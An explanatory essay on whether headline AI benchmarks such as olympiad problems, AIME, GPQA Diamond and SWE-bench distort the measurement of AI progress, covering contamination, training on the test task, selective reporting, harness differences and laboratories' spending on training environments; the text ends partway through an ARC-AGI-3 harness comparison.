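# Do Headline Benchmarks Such as Olympiad Problems Distort the Measure of AI Progress?

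## What are headline benchmarks, and what is the worry about them?

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A headline benchmark is one whose results a laboratory features when it announces a model. It can be a contest written for people, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, or a test written for machines. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks independently of the developers, notes that the scores inform everyone from researchers to the general public about what AI can do and how fast it is improving. The worry is that laboratories put so much effort into a few well-known tests that the scores rise faster than general ability, and that everyone who relies on them then overestimates progress.

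Six tests come up again and again in the debate:

- The International Mathematical Olympiad, which the IMO organisers call the world championship for high-school students, consists of six problems over two days; contestants write full proofs, and each problem is worth up to 7 points, for a maximum of 42.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a three-hour paper of 15 questions that the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) sets on the way to choosing the US olympiad team; every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
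- GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, hard enough that a specialist in another science struggles with them even with access to the web.
- SWE-bench gives a model a body of real software and a report of a fault in it, and the model has to write a working repair; most laboratories quote SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 faults that people have checked.
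- FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, contains hundreds of original problems that can take experienced mathematicians hours or days.
- ARC-AGI is a series of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few worked examples and applies it to a new case. Despite the name, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points out, it tests one form of abstraction and not general intelligence.

### How a tester produces a score

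GPQA Diamond is among the simplest benchmarks to run. The tester puts each question and its four options into the same prompt, which tells the model to answer and end with a letter. The tester also sets a "temperature", which controls how random the model's wording is. A program then searches each reply for the letter and compares it with the answer key, and the score is the share of matches.

Even so, the score can vary. When Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures on one open model, gpt-oss, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions the difference was not statistically significant. If a model has a 77% chance of answering each of 198 questions correctly, the standard error of one run is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points, so a gap of six points could be luck. Epoch AI therefore runs most models 16 times on this test and averages the results.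 Scores on a single AIME paper are much coarser, since each question is worth nearly seven percentage points.

SWE-bench needs a more complex setup. A model has to open files, edit them and run commands over many steps, which it can do only through a harness, the software that supplies its tools and memory and sets its number of attempts. Automatic tests then run the repaired code. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness alone changed scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. A standard harness makes comparisons fairer, while the best commercial one gives a better idea of the most a model can do. When each model has a customised harness, the harness's maker may have tuned it to the test.

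Some outputs cannot be checked automatically, so a second language model or a person has to judge them. At the olympiad, a national team leader and the organisers' coordinators agree on a mark for each solution, and disputes go to a jury. At the 2025 contest, where the laboratories won their gold medals, official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria they used for the students. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, considers this a methodological advance that hardly anyone noticed.

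The available evidence suggests that laboratories rarely report false scores. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its independent runs, for models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that most agreed closely. One exception was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic claimed 65% in October 2024 and Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the discrepancy to test settings. GPQA is only one benchmark, and an easy one to replicate, but these results shift the concern from whether laboratories report their scores honestly to how they achieve them.

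### Where a developer can influence the result

Targeting means choosing training data, training tasks, test settings or reported results with a particular benchmark in mind. Developers can do this at every stage of building and testing a model.

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and the developer hardly has to choose what goes in. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that the answer to the question of which data to use was "everything". That includes published tests, so test questions or answers can end up in the training data without anyone intending it. Their presence there is called contamination. A developer can also train on the test task, which means using material of the same kind as a test but not its actual questions.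 This is like working through twenty years of past papers before an exam, while contamination is like seeing the exam paper in advance. Few people would call practising on past papers cheating, and a pupil may well learn some mathematics from it.

Supervised fine-tuning is the next stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate written example answers, often from a stronger model. For *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) had a large model write out solutions to mathematics problems, kept only those that ended in the right answer, and trained a smaller model to reproduce them.

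They also trained a copy of the same small model on the same problems by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards the attempts that earn a reward. This copy received no worked solutions, only a reward when its final answer was correct. Sutskever explains that in this method the model may take thousands of steps before it proposes a solution. A grader then scores the solution, and that score is used as the training signal for every step.

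Reinforcement learning therefore depends on a supply of training environments, which are sets of automatically graded tasks, and someone does have to choose which ones to build. Sutskever told Patel that, from what he hears, all the companies have teams producing new environments. He suspects that these teams, perhaps unintentionally, take inspiration from the tests they want the next release to do well on. He offered this as a possible explanation, and it rests partly on hearsay, but he is well placed to guess.

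Finally, a developer can raise a score after training, without changing the model, by using more inference compute, which is the computation a model uses while answering. The developer can let the model reason for longer, or have it make many attempts and submit the best. The gain is real, since a customer who pays for the same computation and uses the same harness should get the same quality of answer. But two scores on one benchmark may reflect quite different amounts of computation.

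### Why contest mathematics attracts so much of the effort

Part of the reason is practical. Huan and colleagues note that the problems are well posed, the solutions are unambiguous, and checking one often means comparing a single number. AIME is close to ideal in this respect because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A blind guess is right one time in a thousand, compared with one time in four on GPQA, so a correct AIME answer is fairly good evidence that the model worked the problem out or remembered it. Answers that are easy to check and hard to guess also make good training rewards. Olympiad proofs are less convenient because a grader has to read them.

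Contest mathematics also fits the way researchers have built tests of reasoning. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the recipe as text only, easy to grade, and within an expert's reach in a few hours. The essay calls this recipe obsolete because the best models have saturated many such tests, meaning that they score so near the top that the test no longer separates them. Unlike a fixed list of questions, contests have new problems every year. Running a model promptly on the new problems provides a held-out test, which is one whose questions were kept from developers or written after the model was trained.

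Prestige is another attraction of the olympiad. It dates from 1959 and draws more than 600 students from over 110 countries, and the IMO organisers say that in some years no contestant solves all six problems. Newspaper readers who have never heard of GPQA know roughly what a gold medal means. Publicity is only part of the attraction, since many researchers regard mathematics as the foundation of the sciences, and a machine that reasons precisely about it would be worth having even without a contest.

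Chess is the older precedent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Burnham, who is generally optimistic about benchmarks, said on an Epoch AI podcast that this was a milestone but not a sign that general AI was coming. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, complained that computer chess had become "more of a sport than a vehicle for science".

### Three claims inside the worry

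People who say that headline benchmarks distort the picture are usually making three claims at once, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One part of the worry is that laboratories concentrate their effort on a few publicised tests. This is a claim about their conduct, so the evidence would be what they disclose about training, which data and environments they buy, and which results they choose to feature. Such concentration need not do any harm. If practising olympiad problems made a model better at everything, a laboratory could train it on little else and its scores would still be a fair guide to its general ability.

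Another worry is score inflation, the part of a rise in scores on the favoured tests that does not reflect a rise in the ability they are meant to measure. Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, gives a reason to expect it. The natural check is a held-out test of the same ability, where a sharp drop on new questions suggests contamination or something like it. But this check can miss the effect of training on the test task, because next year's AIME looks a lot like last year's. Burnham would add tests that attract little notice, and Epoch AI has a set of chess puzzles for this purpose. A model that can reason through very hard mathematics ought to manage them, and laboratories presumably do not train for them much. Models have made only halting progress on them. He thinks that ARC-AGI, by contrast, became too famous and that developers have optimised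 for it to some extent.

The remaining claim is that gains from contest problems transfer poorly, meaning that training on them does little to improve a model at other kinds of task. Sutskever illustrated this for Patel with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would bet on the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. The analogy doesn't prove the claim. Settling the matter requires training a model on mathematics alone and then testing it on other kinds of task, as Huan and colleagues did.

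These claims differ from the complaint that benchmark scores provide too little evidence of practical usefulness. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, admits that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer questions like those in GPQA, he would have predicted far larger economic effects than those that followed when models got half of them right. Burnham replies that people expected too much, because a good GPQA score, barring cheating, shows only that a model can answer self-contained science questions of that sort, not that it can run a laboratory. Both can be right even if nobody optimized models for the test, because any examination leaves out most of what matters in a job.

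Uneven ability is also weak evidence, on its own, that laboratories target a benchmark. Stanford HAI compares the 2025 olympiad gold with a test of reading analogue clocks, on which the best model in March 2026 was right about half the time and people about 90% of the time. The two results come from different models, and clock reading depends on vision, which the olympiad barely tests. The same gap might have appeared even if no laboratory had targeted the olympiad.

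### Which kind of progress?

"Progress" can mean the level of ability that models have reached, how fast that level is changing, or how one model ranks against another. A model's score can be written as S = A + I, where A is the score its ability alone would earn and I is the inflation. The error in the level is then I, the error in the rate is the change in I over time, and the error in a comparison between two models is the difference between their values of I.

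Suppose the best score on a test rises from 50 to 70 in a year. If targeting inflates both scores by 10 points, the 20-point rise is still real. If the inflation grows from 10 points to 20, ability has risen by only 10 points, half the apparent gain. Someone measuring how fast AI is improving can therefore tolerate a good deal of targeting, provided that its effect stays constant, but someone judging whether a model can do a particular job can't, because the score itself is too high.

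Rankings are more easily distorted because the gaps between models are so small. In February 2026, according to Stanford HAI, the ten leading models on SWE-bench Verified scored between about 71% and 77% when all were run in the same harness. Epoch AI found that changing the harness shifted scores by more than that whole range, so a little extra tuning by one laboratory could change the order. If every laboratory tuned with equal success, the order would stay the same, even though every score would be too high.

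Saturation distorts the measure in the opposite direction. Once models approach full marks, as they have on GPQA, the score has almost no room left to rise, so further gains in ability don't show up. A chart of that benchmark alone would then suggest that progress had stalled, even though it may not have.

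## How far do laboratories aim their work at publicised tests?

Laboratories do not publish how much of their effort goes into any particular benchmark, and some try to hide it. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people at AI laboratories and the start-ups that supply them for Epoch AI's newsletter, list confidentiality about training priorities among the reasons laboratories build training environments in-house. Laboratories that buy environments can also pay for secrecy. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* (2026), an article about American companies that sell training data to Chinese laboratories, reports that American laboratories may pay four or five times more for an exclusive product, partly to keep their training recipes to themselves. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) reports that there are no good statistics even on laboratories' total spending on training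 data.

Outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as accounts from people who have worked in the laboratories, the benchmarks companies choose to announce, and the training material they buy.

### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, argued in his November 2025 interview with Patel that laboratories do aim at tests. He was trying to explain why models do very well on hard tests while their economic impact lags far behind, and why they make mistakes that are hard to reconcile with their scores. In his example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the programmer points that one out, it brings back the first.

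Sutskever offered two possible explanations. One, which he called more whimsical, is that reinforcement learning makes models too narrowly focused to get basic things right. The other, about how training tasks are chosen, depends on four premises, some much stronger than others.

He begins with the uncontroversial point that reinforcement learning, unlike pre-training, forces developers to choose what to train on from the enormous range of environments they could build.

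His claim that all the companies have teams producing new environments is hearsay, but later evidence supports it. Barber and Denain point to job postings for such work at xAI and Anthropic, and the founder of one environment company told them that laboratories had recently taken substantially more of this work in-house.

The argument depends most on the next premise, that these teams take inspiration from the tests they want the next release to do well on. Sutskever thinks they do so "inadvertently", so he isn't accusing anyone of cheating, and he named no laboratory or environment as an example.

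Some indirect evidence supports him. Barber and Denain describe coding environments that closely resemble SWE-bench Verified, and the company Prime Intellect offers bounties for new environments, including some that copy prominent benchmarks. But these resemblances are weak evidence of motive. Customers also pay for software repairs, and running automatic tests is the easiest way to grade a repair, so a laboratory that had never heard of SWE-bench might have built much the same thing. Contest mathematics has less commercial value, but it too has an innocent appeal, because the tasks are cheap to produce and need no simulated software.

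Sutskever's last premise is that models generalise much worse than people do, which he regards as the most fundamental problem. His explanation depends on this, because training aimed at tests would be harmless if what models learned from it carried over to everything else.

Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming, one who has practised for 10,000 hours and another who has practised for 100. He thinks that models are an extreme version of the first student. Developers collect every competition problem they can find, generate variations, and train the model on all of them. The model can then readily use every standard algorithm, but he sees no reason to expect this preparation to carry over to other things. When Patel asked what the second student had before starting those 100 hours, Sutskever could only call it the "it" factor.

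Doing very well on a test after 100 hours of practice is evidence of general talent, while the same result after 10,000 hours is largely evidence of practice. Someone who sees only the result can't tell the two apart, and readers of a laboratory's announcement are in roughly that position.

The comparison with a student is less apt when it comes to trade-offs. A student who spends 10,000 hours on contests can't spend them on anything else, whereas a laboratory with enough money and computers can train one model on contests, spreadsheets and legal documents. Patel himself raised the possibility that if contest practice doesn't give a model good judgement about software, the laboratory could add environments that train judgement. The alternative he saw was to find a way of learning in which practice in one environment improves performance in another.

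It was also Patel, not Sutskever, who suggested that the real reward hackers are the human researchers who focus too much on the tests. Reward hacking is when a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. The remark was only Patel's interpretation, as host, of a conjecture by Sutskever, his guest.

People tend to state the conjecture more firmly when they repeat it. Stephanie Palazzolo, covering the interview for The Information, placed Sutskever among a growing number of researchers who doubt that reinforcement learning will lead to human-level AI. She opens her article by stating as fact that researchers use the method to help models ace evaluations, whereas Sutskever had said only that this "could explain a lot". Even if all four premises are true, other causes, such as slow adoption and the many parts of a job that no examination covers, could account for much of the gap between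 scores and economic impact. Sutskever also runs a company that is betting on new research ideas over further scaling, which gives him an interest in the view that the present method has serious limits.

### What laboratories choose to announce

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the benchmarks that 11 developers publicised in 2025. The researchers chose the developers by their performance on a public chatbot leaderboard and their presence in Stanford's list of notable models. The sample includes OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and four Chinese companies. The researchers went through the announcements of 139 model releases by hand, recorded every benchmark they found, and merged variants of the same test. They excluded technical papers and model cards, where developers often give fuller results, because they wanted to know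 how companies present their models to the public.

Of the 139 releases, 112 came with at least one benchmark result, and the researchers counted 231 different benchmarks. That list is longer than one would expect if every laboratory were concentrating on the same few tests. Most of the benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) appeared in only one developer's releases, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release.

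A few tests, however, appeared often. AIME 2025 was in 46.8% of the announcements that Baack and colleagues analysed, the tenth most frequent benchmark in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16%. Baack and colleagues also count systems that generate images, audio or video as models. A mathematics exam makes no sense for these systems, so AIME's share among language models may have been higher.

Mathematics is prominent in this group. Baack and colleagues report that 41.7% of the 15 most popular benchmarks evaluate mathematics, but that figure is the share of mathematics among all the category labels they assigned, and a benchmark could have several. They labelled ten of the 15 as mathematics, including GPQA Diamond, whose questions, according to the same study, are all in chemistry, physics or biology. Only four of the 15 are purely mathematical, which is still a lot for one school subject: AIME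 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 (a student tournament) and MATH (a collection of competition problems). The International Mathematical Olympiad is not among the 15.

We can't tell from these figures whether laboratories concentrate their work on these benchmarks or just report them selectively, because announcements include only what laboratories chose to show. Baack and colleagues acknowledge that the highlighted benchmarks are probably a curated subset of what each company runs internally.

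Suppose one laboratory builds thousands of AIME-style training tasks and then announces its AIME score. Another trains with no test in mind, runs 100 benchmarks on the finished model, and features the ten on which it did best. Both announcements flatter the model, the first because the laboratory trained for the test and the second mostly because the laboratory left out the other 90 results.

The many rarely used benchmarks fit the second laboratory better, because developers who pick tests to suit each model would make many one-off choices. Such developers would also vary in what they say a test measures, and Baack and colleagues found many examples of this. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes presented it as a test of reasoning. The researchers also counted 36 benchmarks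 that a developer had at least partly created and then used on its own models. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own.

Other reasons for a long tail are more innocent. New kinds of product need new tests, and 28.1% of the benchmarks came out in 2025, so other developers had little time to adopt them.

AIME and GPQA Diamond better fit the idea that laboratories concentrate their work on publicised tests. Once readers expect to see a particular score, a laboratory that leaves it out invites suspicion, so it can't report the test only when the result is good. That gives every laboratory a reason to prepare for the test, but doesn't prove that they all did.

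Commercial pressure adds to that reason. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 critical studies from 2014 to 2024. They write that high scores attract customers and investors, and that researchers have little incentive to publicise weaknesses. One of the studies they cite found that most research communities in machine learning were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets. This is compatible with the fragmentation in the 2025 announcements, because a company can feature the same few tests as everyone else and add several that nobody else uses.

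Baack and colleagues found that, as 2025 went on, tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge appeared less often in announcements, and tests of multi-step work with software tools more often. With only one year of data, they couldn't say whether this continued a longer trend.

### What laboratories buy

Purchases of training material are better evidence of effort than announcements, because a laboratory pays for them before it knows how the model will score. *Feeding the machine* gives rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that laboratories spent over $10 billion on training data in 2025, with about five companies accounting for the vast majority. According to financial documents seen by The Information (*Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, 2026), one supplier, Mercor, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about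 91% of it from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

Both figures cover training data of every kind. For environments alone, Barber and Denain cite an earlier press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the year from September 2025. Anthropic may not have spent that much, but demand for this kind of training was clearly growing fast. Chetan Rane, a product head at the data company Scale AI, told Kantrowitz for *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026) that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the firm's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. Rane sells these services, so he has a reason to talk up the trend.

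Most of Barber and Denain's sources on price put a single task at $200 to $2,000, though especially complex software tasks occasionally reach $20,000. A replica of a simple website where a model can practise clicking and typing costs around $20,000, while one interviewee quoted about $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product like Slack. If Anthropic had spent the whole $1 billion on tasks at $2,000 each, it would have bought half a million.

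Nobody outside the laboratories has a breakdown of how much of this buying is aimed at publicised tests, but there are some accounts of what the buyers want. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), Kourabi and the industry analyst Dylan Patel count more than 35 companies that sell environments. They say coding environments are in the highest demand, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of replica websites to train an agent that uses a browser. They believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers and is expanding from coding into computer use and biology. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams do much of the buying, with an emphasis on coding and computer use.

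None of that looks like preparation for a mathematics contest. Kourabi and Patel do say that OpenAI's olympiad model benefited from large amounts of mathematics and code data. That shows investment in the two subjects, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI was aiming at the olympiad itself.

Mathematics was more important when this kind of training began. Barber and Denain trace the current wave to o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. One researcher told them that those two subjects are still the most plentiful. But another interviewee said that "math might be shrinking", and a founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. The founder's claim is a seller's impression that needs experiments to back it up.

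Saturation may be another reason for the decline. Reinforcement learning works by comparing good attempts with bad ones, so the model learns nothing from a task it always solves. One person told Barber and Denain that a developer might discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. As models approach full marks on AIME, similar problems become poor training material. A laboratory could move on from contest mathematics for this reason alone, even if it cared about publicity as much as before.

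ChinaTalk reports that American firms sell Chinese laboratories roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, some of it in the form of training environments. Chinese laboratories have reportedly bought exactly the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those products work. Shared training material could inflate several laboratories' scores by similar amounts, and the inflation would not show in their ranking.

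### Do paying customers pull the work elsewhere?

A natural reply to Sutskever is that well-funded laboratories have to satisfy customers, few of whom need a model that solves olympiad problems. A company that wants to sell software to accountants has to make it good at accounting, regardless of its AIME score.

Laboratories' buying patterns suggest that they aim at more than publicised tests. Barber and Denain found that one of the main areas of growth was office work, such as filing an expense report or updating customer records. Rane told Kantrowitz that laboratories had begun to diverge. A year earlier, he said, they were all trying to build basic intelligence and keep up with one another, but by February 2026 some were concentrating on coding, others on business customers, and perhaps others on consumers. They would have less reason to diverge if they cared only about the same famous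 tests.

So the reply is probably right about where most of the money goes. It is much less reassuring about the scores, because preparing for a test is cheap for these companies. Suppose a laboratory commissioned 5,000 new contest-style problems at $2,000 each, for a total of $10 million. Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, estimates that laboratories use about $2,400 worth of computation per task in reinforcement learning, which would add another $12 million. Barber and Denain cite a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's spending on research computation in 2026. The combined $22 million would be just over 0.1% of that.

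Spending at test time can be even smaller. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation to get a high score on ARC-AGI, which is a lot for one test but little for a company of that size. A laboratory can devote nearly all its effort to customers and still prepare thoroughly for the few tests it expects newspapers to report.

The goals of winning customers and gaining publicity overlap, since a good score helps to win customers. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories concentrate on what is both valuable and quantifiable, and that office work suits them because it is both. This suggests that laboratories could start targeting tests in new areas where there is money to be made. Kourabi and Patel describe a shift from tests of abstract knowledge towards tests of useful work, such as OpenAI's GDPval, in which models attempt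 tasks from 44 occupations, including preparing a tax return, and experts compare the results with a professional's. A laboratory that trained its model on tax returns to do well on GDPval would be targeting a benchmark just as surely as one that trained on olympiad problems, but it would be training the model to do work that people already pay accountants to do.

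## How can aiming at a test raise the score more than the ability?

Goodhart's law is the usual explanation. In the economist Charles Goodhart's own words, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of a public chatbot ranking, uses the line as its epigraph. This wording is more useful here than the familiar paraphrase about measures and targets because it specifies that a regularity collapses. Suppose that, among models nobody has prepared for a test, those that solve more contest problems also reason better elsewhere, because both depend on some of the same skills. A developer who works directly on the contest score can raise it without improving those skills, and the score then becomes a weaker predictor of reasoning elsewhere.

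The law doesn't specify when effort will shift or by how much. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled this in a 1991 paper on how employers should pay people who have several tasks. One of their examples is a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test results and therefore drills the tested skills at the expense of curiosity and creative thinking.

In a simple version, an employee spends effort t₁ on a task the employer can measure and t₂ on one the employer can't. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus b for each unit of measured output. The burden on the employee, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total effort, but only effort on the measured task earns b, so any bonus above zero draws all the effort there. With no bonus, an employee who doesn't mind a certain amount of work has no reason to favour either task and will divide the effort as the employer asks. Holmström and Milgrom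 concluded that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best bonus may be zero, even when the employer can measure the other task perfectly.

If a laboratory replaces the employee and publicity replaces the bonus, the multitask model predicts that work on unmeasured abilities will suffer. But this holds only if that work competes with test preparation for the same effort, and preparing for one test probably takes too little of a large laboratory's budget to displace much. The model therefore explains neglect better than it explains score inflation. A laboratory can publish inflated scores in several ways without neglecting other abilities.

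### Contamination

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a clear case. OpenAI had created the benchmark, a set of 500 software faults, but in February 2026 it recommended that everyone switch to another. The tasks come from open-source projects that many AI developers use as training material. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could, for some tasks, reproduce the original human repair or give details of the problem statement word for word, so the models must have seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training.

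This shows that contamination occurred, but not how many points it added, because a model that can recite a repair might have worked it out anyway. Memory is more valuable, however, because some of the benchmark's tests reject correct repairs. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found such tests in at least 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that remembers the original repair will pass these tests, even where a sound repair of its own might fail. Differences between the highest-scoring models may therefore reflect memory more than skill.

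Developers can screen their training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a screen that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 questions, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meanings. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a search for identical text can miss paraphrased test questions, and that test material can also enter training data through other datasets derived from a benchmark. Testers can help by keeping their own records out of training data. Epoch AI makes visitors solve a CAPTCHA before they can read its logs of test runs, to keep out programs that collect web pages for training.

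### Training on the test task

A model can gain points from practice without seeing any test questions. On GPQA Diamond, where blind guessing would score 25%, Epoch AI recorded 15% for an older model, Yi-34B-Chat. The grading program gives credit only if the reply states its answer in the required format, and the model often failed to do that. A little practice with the format could have raised its score by ten points without teaching it any science.

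In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much this kind of practice matters. They tested 56 models with published weights and up to 70 billion parameters on two of the most influential benchmarks of 2022 to 2024: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer material to pre-training.

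Newer models may score higher simply because their developers used more computation, so the researchers fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pre-training, c is the point below which models only guess, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computation. That advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

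Next, the researchers gave every model the same extra training and tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and θ fell to a statistically insignificant half a point on each benchmark. The researchers also created the gap artificially by giving the extra training only to older models, which then scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than copies without it.

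Results from a different question format suggest that contamination doesn't explain the original gap. In the usual MMLU format, a model sees four lettered options and picks one. In the alternative, called cloze, it sees only the question, and the tester checks which of the four answers the model rates as the most probable continuation. With cloze questions, the newer models' advantage on MMLU shrank to less than one point. On two other benchmarks that normally use cloze, newer models had no significant advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice, when a gap of 11 or 12 points appeared. Memorising MMLU wouldn't have produced a gap on other tests, so the newer models seem to have become better at multiple choice without knowing more.

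The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because a model that has studied 600,000 mathematics examples may have learned some mathematics, as a pupil would. The experiment shows that practice accounts for the newer models' lead at equal computation, but it doesn't show that their skill is fake. It does undermine the claim that their developers had found a better way to build models in general. After every model had the same practice, the apparent improvement in the best score for a given amount of computation shrank to between a sixth and a fifth of its original size.

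Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare preparing models for a test to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers didn't ban such training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers don't propose a ban for models either. Giving every model the same preparation is a good remedy where testers can retrain the models, but outsiders usually can't retrain the leading commercial models on equal terms because their weights are secret.

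### Choosing the best of many variants

Developers usually have to choose which of several versions of a model to release. If they pick the version with the highest score on a public test, some of that score will be luck.

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into ratings, and the difference between two models' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

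Singh and colleagues found that the site let a few companies privately test unreleased model variants and publish only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories.

Suppose that all 27 variants were equally good, with a true rating of μ, and that each measured rating was μ plus normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ. The highest of the 27 ratings would, on average, fall near the 97.7th percentile, calculated as (27 − 0.375)/(27 + 0.25). That is 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected rating is about μ + 2σ. The expected excess grows more slowly as variants are added, from 0.56σ with two variants to 1.54σ with ten and 2.25σ with 50.

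The size of this effect in rating points depends on σ. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which were rated 1052 and 1069, each give or take about 21 points. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, σ was about 11, and the highest rating among 27 such copies would be about 21 points too high.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the effect is much smaller. It calculates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, which implies a σ of about 5 and a gain of about 10 points for 27 variants. It adds that users keep voting after a model's release, so the gain from luck gradually disappears.

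On either estimate, the gain from luck is modest. A lead of 10 to 20 points means winning 51% to 53% of the time instead of 50%. But a lead that small can still change a model's position in a crowded ranking, and four other models placed between the two identical copies.

The argument is about variants that differ in quality. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059. Their simulations also produced bigger gains, but the paper's figures conflict: about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another. LMArena says that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is fair if visitors' votes measure what the developer's customers want, but a variant can also win because it suits the Arena's voters in particular. When Singh and colleagues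 raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and submits models to the Arena, while LMArena was defending its own ranking. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the final scores of Meta's private variants, so they had no way to calculate how much Meta gained.

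The same arithmetic applies to any noisy test. With a standard error of 3 points on a single run of GPQA Diamond, a developer who ran 27 equally good variants once each and published the best result could gain as much as 6 points.

### More computation, or a better harness

A developer can also raise a finished model's score by changing the conditions of the test. Suppose a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts. If it may try ten times and can tell when it has succeeded, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The amount of computation behind a score is also an issue with the olympiad medals.

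The harness can matter as much. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the day it launched in September 2026. In this benchmark, a model plays simple turn-based games without instructions, has to discover the rules and the goal, and scores well by finishing in few moves compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested Astra in two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, used for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

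| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Neither higher spending nor longer reasoning explains the gap. Runs in the Provider Adapter cost about $17,000 to $23,000 each, while those in the Standard harness cost about $26,000 to $50,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning effort set to "none" in OpenAI's adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

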